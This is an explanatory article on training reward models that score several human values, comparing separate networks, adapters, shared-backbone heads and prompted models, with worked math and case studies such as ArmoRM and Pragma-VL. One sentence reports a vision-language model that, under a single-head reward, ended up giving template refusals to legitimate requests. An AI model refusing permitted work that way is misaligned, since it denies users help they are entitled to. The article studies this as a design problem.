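# Per-value and joint training of reward models for several human values

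## What is being compared when a reward model must cover several values?

A reward model is a trained function that assigns a numerical score to an output, an action or a sequence of actions. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning, in which an AI system, such as a chatbot, a robot or a route planner, tries different behaviours and shifts towards those that score higher.

A developer could also write the scoring function by hand, but this is hard to do well. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as trial and error, in which an engineer has to pick numbers that produce the wanted behaviour without side effects, and small mistakes in them change the behaviour a lot. A reward model is instead trained on human judgements. People say which of two options is better, and training fits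 a function to many such answers.

Training a reward model gets complicated when "better" covers several values. People want a chatbot's answer to be helpful, honest and safe, and they want a car to be quick without being dangerous or uncomfortable. A developer can train one reward model per value, train a single model for all the values, or choose a design in between.

### From comparisons to scores

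The usual link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one option to the other. If *s*(A) and *s*(B) are the scores of options A and B, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{s(A)}}{e^{s(A)} + e^{s(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s(A)-s(B))}}$$

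Two options with equal scores each have a 0.5 probability of being preferred. A lead of 0.3 raises the higher-scoring option's probability to 0.57, and a lead of 2 raises it to 0.88. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. Training adjusts the model's parameters until these probabilities fit the answers people gave, and the model can then score options that nobody has compared.

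A reward model for text is usually a modified language model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the standard version. A backbone (a large pretrained network) turns the text into internal features, and a head (a small output layer) turns those features into one number. This is a pooled reward model if its training labels already mix the values together, with annotators' preferences recorded but not their reasons.

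### Values, groundings and value systems

The vocabulary for separating such preferences comes largely from a group around Universidad Rey Juan Carlos in Madrid. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) treat a value as a label for an abstract concept that guides behaviour, such as "efficiency". The label has a usable meaning only in a particular domain, where a scoring function measures how far each option promotes the value. A grounding is the full set of these functions, one per value.

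The paper's running example has two car routes to the same destination. The city route is short but congested, so it uses a lot of fuel. The highway route takes slightly longer but uses much less. Efficiency is scored as negative travel time and sustainability as negative fuel use, so scores closer to zero are better.

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total with weights (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
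| City | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The last column depends on a value system, meaning how much weight a person or group gives each value when values conflict. This traveller gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, so the city route totals 2 × (−1.8) + (−2.0) = −5.6. The highway route has the higher total, even though the city route is more efficient and the traveller cares most about efficiency. In a weighted sum, a large gain on one value can make up for a small loss on another. A traveller who put efficiency strictly first and used sustainability only to break ties would take the city route.

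Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that people roughly agree on the grounding and differ in their value systems. This assumption is plausible for travel time, and they suggest it also holds for some values in medicine, such as autonomy. It is less plausible for fairness, which can mean balanced give and take in one setting and an equal distribution of work in another. Where the assumption holds, one grounding can serve many people and only the weights need to change.

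### What one score hides

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the route scores give the city route a 57% chance of winning a comparison on efficiency, a 31% chance on sustainability, and a 45% chance on the weighted total. Someone who sees only the 45% would think the routes were nearly interchangeable, even though the city route scores higher on efficiency and lower on sustainability.

The traveller's choice is just as uninformative. Someone with weights (1, 1) also picks the highway, while someone with weights (3, 1) picks the city route, which scores −7.4 against the highway's −7.5. So we can't tell from the label "highway preferred" which route is more efficient, and it narrows down the traveller's priorities only a little. A pooled model trained on many travellers' choices has to use the same number to represent both facts about the routes and differences in taste.

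Some comparisons have no good answer. Drago and colleagues give the example of speed against safety in a self-driving car, where a person may decline to choose between two options because each is better on one count. They call such options incomparable, which is different from equally good. A single score cannot express this difference because it puts all options in one order. Practitioners commonly discard these comparisons. Keeping them requires a score for each objective, and it also makes training harder. Drago and colleagues prove that, with two or more objectives, no model with the behaviour they want has a convex training problem (one without misleading local optima).

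Pooling can also combine judgments from people who know different things. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical robot whose ordinary operators can tell whether it grasped an object, while only experts can judge grip stability or long-term wear. Merging their answers into one reward dilutes what the experts know. Writing values down as principles doesn't avoid pooling. Constitutional AI is a training method that starts from a list of principles in plain language, but its preference model still reduces them to one number per response, as *Institutional AI* (2026) points out.

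How often values conflict depends on the examples. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) treats the relation between helpfulness and honesty as varying from sample to sample, and isolates 7,500 pairs of responses on which the two disagree. Training a language model on those pairs through a single output head cut its honesty score from 0.30 to 0.07 and its helpfulness score from 0.58 to 0.34. That head produces text rather than scores, so the result is only indirect evidence about reward models. More direct evidence comes from *Pragma-VL* (2026), in which a vision-language model trained against a single-head reward for safety and helpfulness ended up giving template refusals to both harmful and legitimate requests.

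### The designs, from least to most shared

At one extreme, each value has its own network and no parameters are shared. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues do this in a firefighting simulation with two values, professionalism (following good practice) and proximity (saving lives even at great risk). They train each network separately with the same procedure, and both are small, with hidden layers of 50, 100 and 50 units. LEMUR also trains separate models that "share no parameters", each on one teacher's answers. A teacher doesn't correspond exactly to one value, though, because each teacher has their own priorities across several underlying objectives.

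Adapters are appealing because language models, unlike small networks, take a lot of resources to duplicate. An adapter is a small set of trainable weights added to a backbone with fixed weights. The best-known kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) applies to a reward model. LoRA replaces a weight matrix *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are thin matrices, and trains only *B* and *A*. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and a rank (the shorter dimension of *B* and *A*) of 16, that leaves 32,000 trainable weights instead of a million.

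*Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) describes five such models on a 1.5-billion-parameter backbone, each trained on 35,000 comparisons from one text environment, and a sixth trained on all 175,000. The environments are tasks rather than values, but the choice between separate and combined training is the same. The fixed part can also be a reward model that is already trained. *FLoRA* (2025) adds adapter weights to such a model to fit a robot's behaviour to a new user's preferences, so the adapter starts from the model's learned scoring as well as its features.

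Values share more of the model when there is one backbone and a separate head for each value. In the notation of *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025), the score for attribute *k* is $r_k = \mathbf{w}_k^{\top} f_\theta$. All attributes use the same features $f_\theta$, and only the short weight vector $\mathbf{w}_k$ is specific to attribute *k*. With the same architecture, whether a label for one value can affect the score for another depends on whether training changes the backbone. In *IntelliAsk* (2026), the language model stays frozen and only the heads learn, so a label for one objective cannot change the score for another. If the backbone also learns, a label for honesty changes the features from which the safety head computes its score.

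A prompted reward model uses the same parameters for every value, and a developer adds a value by writing another sentence. *RewardAnything* (2025) defines the score as a function of a principle written in plain language, a user's request and a response. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) includes an instruction that tells the model to compare two responses strictly by one given criterion and to return a winner or a tie. Nothing in the model's structure forces it to ignore everything else, so a developer has to test whether it does.

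The pooled reward model is the baseline for all of these. It has no named values and outputs no separate scores to inspect or reweight.

| Design | What belongs to one value | What the values share | Can one value's labels move another value's score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | A whole network | Nothing | No |
| Separate adapters | An adapter and a head | A fixed backbone | No |
| Heads on a frozen backbone | A head | A fixed backbone | No |
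| Heads on a trained backbone | A head | A backbone that learns | Yes |
| Prompted model | A description in the prompt | All parameters | Yes |
| Pooled reward model | Nothing | All parameters and the score | It has no separate scores |

### Three meanings of "joint"

Papers in this area use "joint" loosely, and it helps to ask three things about any design:

- Does each value have its own labels?
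- Does each value have its own parameters?
- Does training fit the scoring functions at the same time as the weights on the values?

Values can have separate labels without having separate parameters. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a single model that outputs scores for several attributes, with a mask that limits training to the attributes annotators labelled for each response. A developer could also do the reverse, giving each value its own network and training them all only on overall choices, but then nothing in the training would make the network named "honesty" measure honesty.

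The terminology is most confusing when it comes to weights. In the paper with the two routes, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues first learn the grounding from comparisons on each value, then estimate each person's weights from their observed choices. In a companion paper, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) learn the grounding and the weights together and call this joint learning. However, each value still has its own network, and the simulated people label every pair of behaviours once per value and once for their overall preference.

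That method is still not fully separate, because the overall preferences also adjust the networks for the individual values. The researchers limit this by prioritizing each value's own labels, and they increase that priority when a value's accuracy drops below its best level so far. LEMUR uses "jointly" in yet another sense. It "jointly learns" its reward models and the behaviour it trains with them, though the reward models share no parameters.

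In per-value training, each value has its own parameters, which only that value's labels update, while in joint training, labels for several values update some shared parameters. A frozen backbone with separate heads therefore counts as per-value training, and the companion paper's method falls in between.

### Why each value's score has to be right

Errors in the scores for individual values can do harm even when they cancel in the weighted total, which is often all that reinforcement learning uses. Suppose a model learns −2.3 for the city route's efficiency and −1.0 for its sustainability, and gets the highway route exactly right. With weights (2, 1), the totals are still −5.6 for the city route and −5.4 for the highway. But the model now ranks the routes wrongly on both values, scoring the highway as more efficient and the city route as more sustainable. A traveller with weights (3, 1)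 should take the city route, but the model gives the highway the higher total.

This is why Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues call two groundings equivalent only if they rank all the options the same way under every allowed set of weights. A developer who wants to serve different people or change the weights later needs this full agreement, but if the developer will only ever use one fixed set of weights, the rankings need to match only under that set.

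Accuracy on a single value needs its own measure because it can be far lower than accuracy on overall preferences. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) defines grounding coherence as the share of people's comparisons about a value that the value's scoring function reproduces, averaged over people. In the companion paper's driving simulation, whose values are achievement, safety and comfort, an existing algorithm called PbMORL reproduced 89% of overall preferences but only 65% of the comparisons about comfort. The new method of Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues reached 91% overall and 75% on comfort. The gap is easy to measure here because the people are simulated and their values are known.

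A system can also match a person's behaviour while getting their values wrong. In a route-choice simulation on part of Shanghai's road network, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues trained a system that matched a simulated driver's routes with no measurable difference. The driver's true weights on sustainability, comfort and efficiency were (0, 0.33, 0.67), but the system estimated (0.15, 0.41, 0.45). Roads that save fuel also tend to save time, so quite different priorities lead to the same routes, and we cannot tell from the routes alone which priorities the driver has.

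Some uses also need a separate score for a single value. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) objects that a weighted sum allows a high enough helpfulness score to offset a severe safety violation. A developer can prevent that by rejecting any response below a minimum safety score, whatever its total score, but how well this works depends on how accurate the safety score is.

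## How is each design trained?

Most of these designs use gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each parameter slightly to lower the loss, a measure of how badly the model's scores fit people's labels. The designs differ in which parameters a given label can change. The simplest design has a separate network for each value.

### One network for one value

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues train their value networks on comparisons instead of examples of good behaviour. Suppose an expert who cares only about safety always takes action *a* when *b* and *c* are also available. Any function that scores *a* highest fits this behaviour, even if it ranks *b* and *c* in the wrong order. A direct comparison of *b* with *c* shows which of the two should score higher.

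Their Algorithm 1 handles one value at a time:

1. Collect comparisons about this value only. Each entry contains two trajectories (sequences of states and actions) and a label *y* between 0 and 1 for how strongly the first beats the second on this value.
2. Create a network with fresh parameters. It takes the features of one state and action and outputs a score for that step. A trajectory's score is the sum over its steps.
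3. Draw a batch of comparisons and use the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the current scores into a predicted probability *p* for each pair.
4. Compute the cross-entropy loss, which is smallest when *p* equals *y*.
5. Move the network's parameters one step against the gradient, then return to step 3 until the planned number of steps is complete.
6. Start again from step 1 for the next value.

With *N* comparisons, the loss in step 4 is

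$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[y_n \log p_n + (1-y_n)\log(1-p_n)\Big]$$

For a single pair, the derivative of this loss with respect to the gap between the two scores is *p* − *y*. In the city and highway example, the Bradley–Terry label for "city over highway" is 0.57 on efficiency. A newly initialized network that scores both routes equally predicts 0.50, so the derivative is −0.07 and the next step raises the city route's score relative to the highway's. On sustainability, the label is 0.31, so the derivative is +0.19 and the next step lowers the city route's relative score. The two networks share no parameters, so these opposite steps don't undo each other.

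The paper's loss equation has the correct sign, but its update line for the algorithm leaves out the minus sign. Code that followed that line literally would push the predictions away from the labels.

In the firefighting simulation, the two values require quite different functions of the same features. Evacuating an occupied area normally earns the full 1.0 for proximity, while its professionalism score falls by 0.2 with each level of fire intensity. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues used 10,000 comparisons, drawn from a pool of 9,000 trajectories of 50 steps each, and trained each value's network for 200 iterations. At each step, the simulated firefighter takes a random action with probability 0.8 and otherwise takes one that serves the value, so the data include plenty of mediocre behaviour that expert demonstrations would leave out.

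### Why the labels are graded

Comparison data usually contain only yes-or-no answers, with *y* equal to 1 or 0. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues instead compute *y* by putting the true scores of the two trajectories into the Bradley–Terry formula. They interpret *y* as a fixed measure of how much better one trajectory is, rather than as the usual probability that someone prefers it.

Graded labels matter because a yes-or-no label records the order of two options but not the distance between them. Suppose everyone agrees that the city route is more efficient, so the label is 1. If the true gap is 0.3, a model that predicts it correctly has a loss of 0.55. Widening the predicted gap to 2 cuts the loss to 0.13, and widening it to 5 cuts the loss to 0.007, so training keeps widening the gap for as long as it runs. With a graded label of 0.57, the loss is lowest at a gap of 0.3.

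The size of the gap affects decisions once several values count. The traveller with weights (2, 1) should take the highway. A model that got both rankings right but stretched the efficiency gap to 2 would send this traveller through the city, because the highway's lead of 0.8 on sustainability would no longer outweigh it.

Yes-or-no answers can carry the same information if many people answer and disagree at the right rate. If 57 out of 100 people call the city route more efficient, the average label is 0.57. But this works only if disagreement shrinks as the gap grows, which the Bradley–Terry model assumes.

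The simulations supply exact graded labels because the true scores are known. For real people, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest asking them to rate each trajectory on a scale from 1 to some maximum and using the ratings in place of the true scores in the formula. Ratings of 4 and 3 then give a label of 0.73, and ratings of 5 and 1 give 0.98. This makes one rating point worth one unit of score. If people used a ten-point scale and doubled all their ratings, the learned gaps would double even though their opinions had not changed.

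### What the two propositions guarantee

Proposition 1 in the same paper says when this procedure recovers a value. It makes four assumptions:

- Some setting of the network's parameters reproduces the true scores.
- The graded labels are exact.
- Training finds the parameters with the lowest possible loss.
- A chain of comparisons connects any two trajectories in the data.

Under these conditions, the learned score of every trajectory in the data equals its true score plus the same constant.

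This follows because the loss on each pair is lowest when *p* equals *y*, and by the first assumption the network can achieve this on all pairs at once. Equal probabilities mean equal score gaps, because the Bradley–Terry probability always rises with the gap. So if the model scores one route 3 points too high, it must also score any route compared with it 3 points too high, and the same is true of every other route through the chain of comparisons. This constant error doesn't change the ranking, since it shifts all options equally.

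Without the chain, the data would split into separate groups of trajectories, each with its own constant, and the model's scores could not be compared between groups. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues chose their pairs so that the chain runs through all the training batches.

Proposition 1 covers only trajectories that appear in the comparisons. Proposition 3 extends the result to every state and action, but it requires the much stronger assumption that both the true and the learned scoring functions are linear in the features. If *p* is the number of features at each step, comparisons among *p* + 1 well-chosen trajectories are enough to recover the function exactly.

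Each gap between two trajectories' scores gives one linear equation for the *p* unknown weights, and *p* + 1 well-chosen trajectories give *p* independent equations. Each trajectory has a row of numbers containing the sum of each feature over its steps, followed by a 1. The trajectories are "well-chosen" if the matrix of these rows has rank *p* + 1, which means that no row is a linear combination of the others. This condition also removes the constant in Proposition 1, because no linear function without an intercept can add the same non-zero amount to the scores of all *p* + 1 trajectories.

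Roads in the Shanghai simulation have three features (fuel use, discomfort and travel time), and each value's true score is the negative of one of these. Four suitable routes would therefore be enough in theory. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues used 7,000 comparisons because a developer generally doesn't know whether the scores are linear or which routes to pick. The firefighting scores follow rules that depend on the context, such as whether anyone is left to evacuate, so Proposition 3 doesn't apply there.

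Neither proposition compares separate networks with a shared one. If a shared network could represent all the true scoring functions at once and training reached the lowest possible total loss, each value's own loss would also be at its minimum, and the argument for Proposition 1 would hold for each value. The case for separate networks therefore depends on the shared network being too small, the data being too few or too noisy, or training failing to reach the best solution.

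### Adding up the losses

In the usual form of joint training, all the values share a backbone $f_\theta$, and each value *k* has its own head with weights $w_k$. Training minimizes a weighted sum of the losses for the *K* values:

$$L(\theta, w_1, \dots, w_K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k \, L_k(\theta, w_k)$$

The loss weight $\alpha_k$ sets how heavily errors on value *k* count in training. It differs from the weight in a value system, which sets how much value *k* counts when someone chooses between options. A developer might give safety a large loss weight because its labels are scarce, and still let users decide how much safety should count.

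*Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* uses this kind of loss for a language model with several output heads. The heads produce text rather than scores, but the arithmetic is the same. Each preference pair goes to the head for its objective. Within a batch, training averages the loss over each objective's pairs before applying the loss weights. With equal weights, 100 pairs about honesty count as much as 1,000 pairs about helpfulness. If training averaged over all 1,100 pairs, helpfulness would have ten times the influence. A separate set of weights mixes the heads when the model generates text, so a user can change the mix without retraining.

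Real datasets rarely label every response for every value. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, combined eight datasets to train a reward model called ArmoRM on 19 objectives. A response from one of these datasets, HelpSteer, has ratings for five objectives and none for the other 14. Wang and colleagues leave the missing ratings out of the loss. In symbols, with $m_{ik}$ equal to 1 if response *i* has a label for value *k* and 0 otherwise,

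$$L_k = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_i m_{ik}\; \ell\big(r_k(x_i),\, y_{ik}\big)$$

where $N_k$ is the number of labels for value *k*, $r_k(x_i)$ is the predicted score, and ℓ is the loss on one label. Filling the blanks with zeros would be a bad mistake. ArmoRM's safety labels use 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe, so the zeros would mark every HelpSteer response as unsafe.

Masking keeps a safety label from changing the helpfulness head, but not from changing a trainable backbone.

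### Ratings and comparisons

The loss ℓ depends on the kind of label. For ratings, it is usually the squared error $(r_k(x_i) - y_{ik})^2$ between the model's score and the rating. For comparisons, it is usually the cross-entropy loss on the difference between two scores.

Wang and colleagues prefer ratings because turning them into comparisons discards information. A pair of responses rated 1 and 5 and a pair rated 2 and 3 both become "the second is better". The graded labels of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues keep the size of the difference between two ratings, but not the ratings themselves. Ratings of 4 and 5 give the same label as ratings of 1 and 2, although the first two responses are good and the other two are poor. This matters to a developer who wants to reject every response below a minimum safety score, because a model trained only on differences has no fixed zero point.

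Ratings are difficult to combine because people and datasets use different scales. HelpSteer's ratings run from 0 to 4, and those in another dataset, UltraFeedback, run from 1 to 10. Wang and colleagues rescale all the ratings to a 0-to-1 range, but they don't merge objectives with similar names. About 200 people in the United States rated HelpSteer's responses for helpfulness, while the language model GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback's under different instructions. ArmoRM therefore has two helpfulness heads, and separate heads for HelpSteer's "correctness" and UltraFeedback's "truthfulness".

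### Which gradients reach the backbone

Differentiating the total loss shows where the values interact:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} = \alpha_k \frac{\partial L_k}{\partial w_k}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k \frac{\partial L_k}{\partial \theta}$$

The head for value *k* appears in only one term of the sum, so only that value's labels contribute to its gradient. The backbone appears in every term, so its gradient is the weighted sum of the gradients from all the terms.

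A small example shows what this sum can do. Suppose the backbone produces a single feature, currently equal for the city and highway routes, and each head multiplies this feature by a weight. Let *d* be the city route's feature minus the highway's. The derivative of the total loss with respect to *d* is

$$\sum_k \alpha_k\,(p_k - y_k)\,w_k$$

The errors are again −0.07 for efficiency and +0.19 for sustainability. If all head and loss weights are 1, the errors sum to +0.12, so the backbone's next step lowers the city route's feature. This improves the sustainability score and worsens the efficiency score, because the sustainability error is larger.

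If the sustainability head's weight is −1 instead, the sum becomes −0.26, the backbone raises the city route's feature, and both scores improve. The labels are the same in both cases, so whether they push the backbone in opposite directions depends on how the heads currently weight the features, which changes during training. With a single pair, updates to the heads can remove the conflict by eventually turning the efficiency weight negative.

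If the backbone has only one feature, separate heads can't make efficiency and sustainability vary independently across many pairs. Each head can only scale that feature or flip its sign, so the ratio between the efficiency gap and the sustainability gap is the same for every pair. The backbone would need a second feature for that ratio to change.

Loss weights also have a different effect when values share parameters. With separate networks, doubling the loss weight for safety only doubles the size of the steps in the safety network, without changing its best solution. With a shared backbone, the same change gives safety more influence over the features that all the heads use. Changing the loss weights then changes the best solution for every value, unless one backbone can fit all the values perfectly.

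### When the backbone stays frozen

Papers often describe a model with several heads and a summed loss as trained "jointly". But if the backbone is frozen, θ is a constant and drops out of the problem. Each term then contains one head and nothing else, so

$$\min_{w_1,\dots,w_K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k L_k(w_k) \;=\; \sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k \min_{w_k} L_k(w_k)$$

for any positive loss weights. Training the heads together is the same problem as training each one alone. No head can gain or lose accuracy from the other values' labels, and adding another value later leaves the existing heads as they were. The same argument applies to separate adapters on a fixed backbone.

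With linear heads and squared error, there is a formula for the answer. Let $F_k$ be the matrix of backbone features for the responses that have a rating for value *k*, and let $y_k$ be the list of those ratings. If no feature is redundant, the best weights are

$$w_k = (F_k^\top F_k)^{-1} F_k^\top y_k$$

and no other value's ratings appear anywhere in it.

The result fails if any term in the loss depends on two heads. A common case is a comparison loss on the weighted total of all the scores, which sends a gradient to every head that contributes to the total. A penalty that pushes the heads to be similar would also link them.

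Some training practices link the heads more weakly, changing the path that training takes but not the best solution. Capping the overall size of the gradient means that a large error on safety shrinks the step for honesty in the same batch. Another such practice is to stop training all the heads when their average accuracy peaks, which may be too early for one value and too late for another. Heads with several layers can also reach different local optima when trained together than when trained apart, but so can two runs of the same head with different random seeds.

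Apart from these side effects, heads on a frozen backbone should come out the same whether they are trained separately or jointly. Comparing the two therefore can't show whether training on one value helps or harms the others. To test that, an experiment has to let the labels for several values change some of the same parameters.

### ArmoRM's heads and gating network

ArmoRM's value scores come from per-value training, although the paper's equation describes joint training. The equation minimizes the regression loss over both the backbone and the heads, but Wang and colleagues kept the backbone frozen in their implementation. They ran the responses through it once, saved the features, and fitted the final linear layer on a CPU with a standard linear regression routine. Because the backbone was frozen and they skipped missing ratings, each of the 19 heads depends only on its own objective's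 ratings.

Pooled preferences had already shaped the features before any of the 19 heads existed. The backbone came from an existing reward model, which was built on the language model Llama-3 8B and trained with the Bradley–Terry loss on preference pairs. If that training discarded information the honesty head needs, more honesty ratings cannot recover it while the backbone is frozen.

Wang and colleagues then combine the 19 scores with a gating network, a small network that weights the objectives separately for each prompt. It passes the backbone's features for the prompt through three hidden layers of 1,024 units and outputs 19 non-negative weights that add up to 1. The weights are meant to give safety a large weight when a prompt could easily lead to an unsafe response, and to give helpfulness the largest weight when the prompt is a mathematics problem. The network does not receive the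 response, so two answers to the same prompt always get the same weights.

Before the weighting, Wang and colleagues correct for length. Most of the 19 scores rise with verbosity, and non-negative weights would carry that bias into the total. They replace each score $r_i$ with

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}$$

and choose $\lambda_i$ so that the corrected score has no rank correlation with the verbosity score on UltraFeedback. This lets one value affect the others after training has finished. The verbosity ratings can't change the honesty head, but they do change the honesty score that enters the total.

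The gating network learns from preference pairs, with the backbone and the 19 heads all frozen. For each pair, training computes the total scores $R_1$ of the chosen response and $R_2$ of the rejected one, and minimizes

$$-\log \frac{e^{\beta R_1}}{e^{\beta R_1}+e^{\beta R_2}}$$

The learned factor β starts at 100. It is needed because the ratings run from 0 to 1 and the weights add up to 1, so the gaps between totals are small. A gap of 0.05 gives a probability of only 0.51 without β, and 0.99 when β is 100.

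Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also learn the value scores before the weights, so in both designs the evidence about overall choices can't distort what the model has learned about a single value. However, they estimate one set of weights for each person, while ArmoRM's weights vary with the prompt and are the same for everyone.

### IntelliAsk's heads on a frozen backbone

*IntelliAsk* uses reinforcement learning to train a model that writes questions about research papers, as a peer reviewer would. Its reward model, IntelliReward, scores each question on three objectives:

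- effort, or whether answering the question takes real thought;
- evidence, or whether specific content from the paper backs it up;
- grounding, or whether it is about this paper and could not be asked of almost any other.

Expert annotators gave yes-or-no labels on all three objectives for 572 pairs of a question and a paper.

The frozen backbone is gpt-oss-20b, a language model with about 20 billion parameters. It receives the paper's text and the question, and the reward model condenses its internal features over the last 50 output tokens into a list of 2,880 numbers. Each objective has its own head, much larger than ArmoRM's, which splits the list into segments, processes them with a small transformer (the kind of network used in language models), and predicts yes or no. The loss is the sum of the three heads' cross-entropy losses. Training updates only the heads and takes less than 30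 minutes on a single GPU.

This sum is equivalent to three separate problems, by the frozen-backbone result. Training the same heads with a trainable backbone, which is joint training in the strict sense, changed mean accuracy by only about one percentage point.

IntelliReward's final score is the number of heads that predict "yes", from 0 to 3, with no learned weights on the objectives. This discards the heads' confidence, so a question that narrowly passes on all three objectives gets the same reward as one that passes easily.

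### Pragma-VL's parallel and sequential versions

*Pragma-VL* trains the backbone along with the heads, and it learns the value scores and the overall score at the same time. Its reward model scores answers to questions about images, using training labels from GPT-4o. GPT-4o rated each answer's helpfulness and harmlessness from −2 to 2 and chose one of five pairs of weights depending on the question. A harmless question gets the weights (1, 0), so only helpfulness counts, and an explicitly dangerous request gets (0, 1). GPT-4o labelled each answer five times, and the researchers used the most common scores. They also adjusted the weights, partly at random, according to how much the scores for each value varied across the five rounds.

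The reward model has three heads on a shared backbone, for helpfulness, harmlessness and the weighted overall score. Its loss combines comparisons with ratings:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{comparison}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{rating}}$$

The comparison loss applies only to the overall score and uses 7,853 pairs of answers. The rating loss uses 13,802 examples and, as the paper writes it, covers all three outputs. The two losses have equal weight. Training updates the heads, LoRA adapters in the image encoder and the language model, and the component that connects those two networks. The original backbone weights stay fixed, but this is still joint training because all the labels update the same adapters. A comparison of overall quality can therefore change the harmlessness score, even though it sends no gradient to the harmlessness head.

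The paper's phrase "two-stage design" refers to the chatbot's training. The chatbot first goes through supervised training to improve at recognizing risks in images, then through reinforcement learning against the finished reward model. The reward model is trained in a single stage.

The paper's two-stage reward model is a baseline, which the researchers call sequential. In the first stage, the helpfulness and harmlessness heads and the shared backbone learn from ratings. In the second, all of these are frozen, and a small network called a meta-voter learns to combine the two scores into an overall score. The freeze prevents labels about overall quality from changing either score, but helpfulness and harmlessness labels still both affect the shared backbone during the first stage.

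The meta-voter in the sequential version receives only the two scores, with no information about the question. Suppose the answers to two different questions both score 2 on helpfulness and −1 on harmlessness. If the weights are (1, 0) for the first question and (0, 1) for the second, the overall scores should be 2 and −1, but the meta-voter has to output the same number for both. The overall head in the parallel version uses the backbone's features, so it can distinguish the two questions. When the parallel version scores better, some of its lead may come from this extra information rather than from the order of training. A developer can freeze the value scores and still take the prompt into account, as ArmoRM does with its gating network.

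*Pragma-VL* also gives a proof that parallel training has lower error than sequential training. The proof assumes that the second stage of sequential training moves the model's parameters away from the best fit for helpfulness and harmlessness. In the sequential version that the researchers tested, those parameters are frozen during the second stage, so the proof describes a different procedure.

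### Which labels change which parameters

The table separates labels about a single value from evidence about overall preferences because, in several designs, only one of the two can affect the value scores.

| Design | What one value's labels change | What overall preferences change |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks (Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues) | That value's network | Only the weights on the values, which a later step estimates from behaviour |
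| Separate adapters on a fixed backbone | That value's adapter and head | Nothing, unless the developer adds a step that learns weights |
| Heads on a frozen backbone, with a gating network (ArmoRM) | That value's head | The gating network |
| Heads on a frozen backbone, with a fixed sum (IntelliReward) | That value's head | Nothing, since training uses no such labels |
| Heads on a trained backbone, then a meta-voter (*Pragma-VL*'s sequential baseline) | That value's head and the shared backbone | The meta-voter |
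| Heads on a trained backbone, with an overall head (*Pragma-VL*'s parallel version) | That value's head and the shared adapters and connector | The overall head and the shared adapters and connector |
| Prompted model | All trainable parameters | All trainable parameters |
| Pooled reward model | Nothing, since it has no labels for single values | All trainable parameters |

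## Why might a separate model learn a value more accurately?

When values share trainable parameters, training on one can make the model less accurate on another, which researchers call negative transfer. *Scalable Multi-Objective and Meta Reinforcement Learning via Gradient Estimation* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) defines negative transfer between two objectives as occurring when training on both together gives a lower average reward than training on each alone. But if joint training lowers accuracy on comfort by five points and raises accuracy on safety by six, the average still rises. For reward models, it makes more sense to count any loss of accuracy on a single value as negative transfer.

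Separate networks can't have negative transfer, because no label for one value affects another value's parameters. A shared model has it only under certain conditions, such as when the shared part is too small for all the values, their gradients oppose each other, one value dominates training, or training stops at a point that suits only some values. A developer can often fix these problems without splitting the model completely.

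### A two-feature example

Suppose every response has two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Value A's true score is $x_1$, and value B's is $0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2$. Each value can be drawn as an arrow of length 1 in the plane of the two features. The correlation between the two scores is 0.6, which is the cosine of the angle between the arrows, so the angle is about 53.1°.

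Now let the values share a representation with only one dimension. The backbone computes a single number,

$$z = \cos\varphi \; x_1 + \sin\varphi \; x_2$$

and each value's head multiplies *z* by its own weight. The two values have to share the direction φ. If that direction is at an angle δ from a value's arrow, *z* has a correlation of cos δ with the value's true score, and the best head explains a share cos² δ of the variation in it.

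With squared error and equal loss weights, training looks for the φ that maximizes

$$\cos^2\varphi + \cos^2(53.1^\circ - \varphi)$$

The best direction is halfway between the arrows, at 26.6° from each, so the model explains cos²(26.6°) = 80% of the variation in each value.

For two responses chosen at random, the difference between their true scores and the difference between their predicted scores are both normally distributed, with a correlation of cos δ. The model ranks the pair correctly when the two differences have the same sign, which happens with probability 1 − δ/180°, or 85% for δ = 26.6°.

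If errors on A count nine times as much as errors on B, training maximizes $0.9\cos^2\varphi + 0.1\cos^2(53.1^\circ - \varphi)$ instead. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\tan 2\varphi = \frac{0.1\,\sin(106.3^\circ)}{0.9 + 0.1\,\cos(106.3^\circ)} = \frac{0.096}{0.872} = 0.11$$

so φ is about 3.1°. The shared direction is now almost on top of A's arrow and 50.0° from B's.

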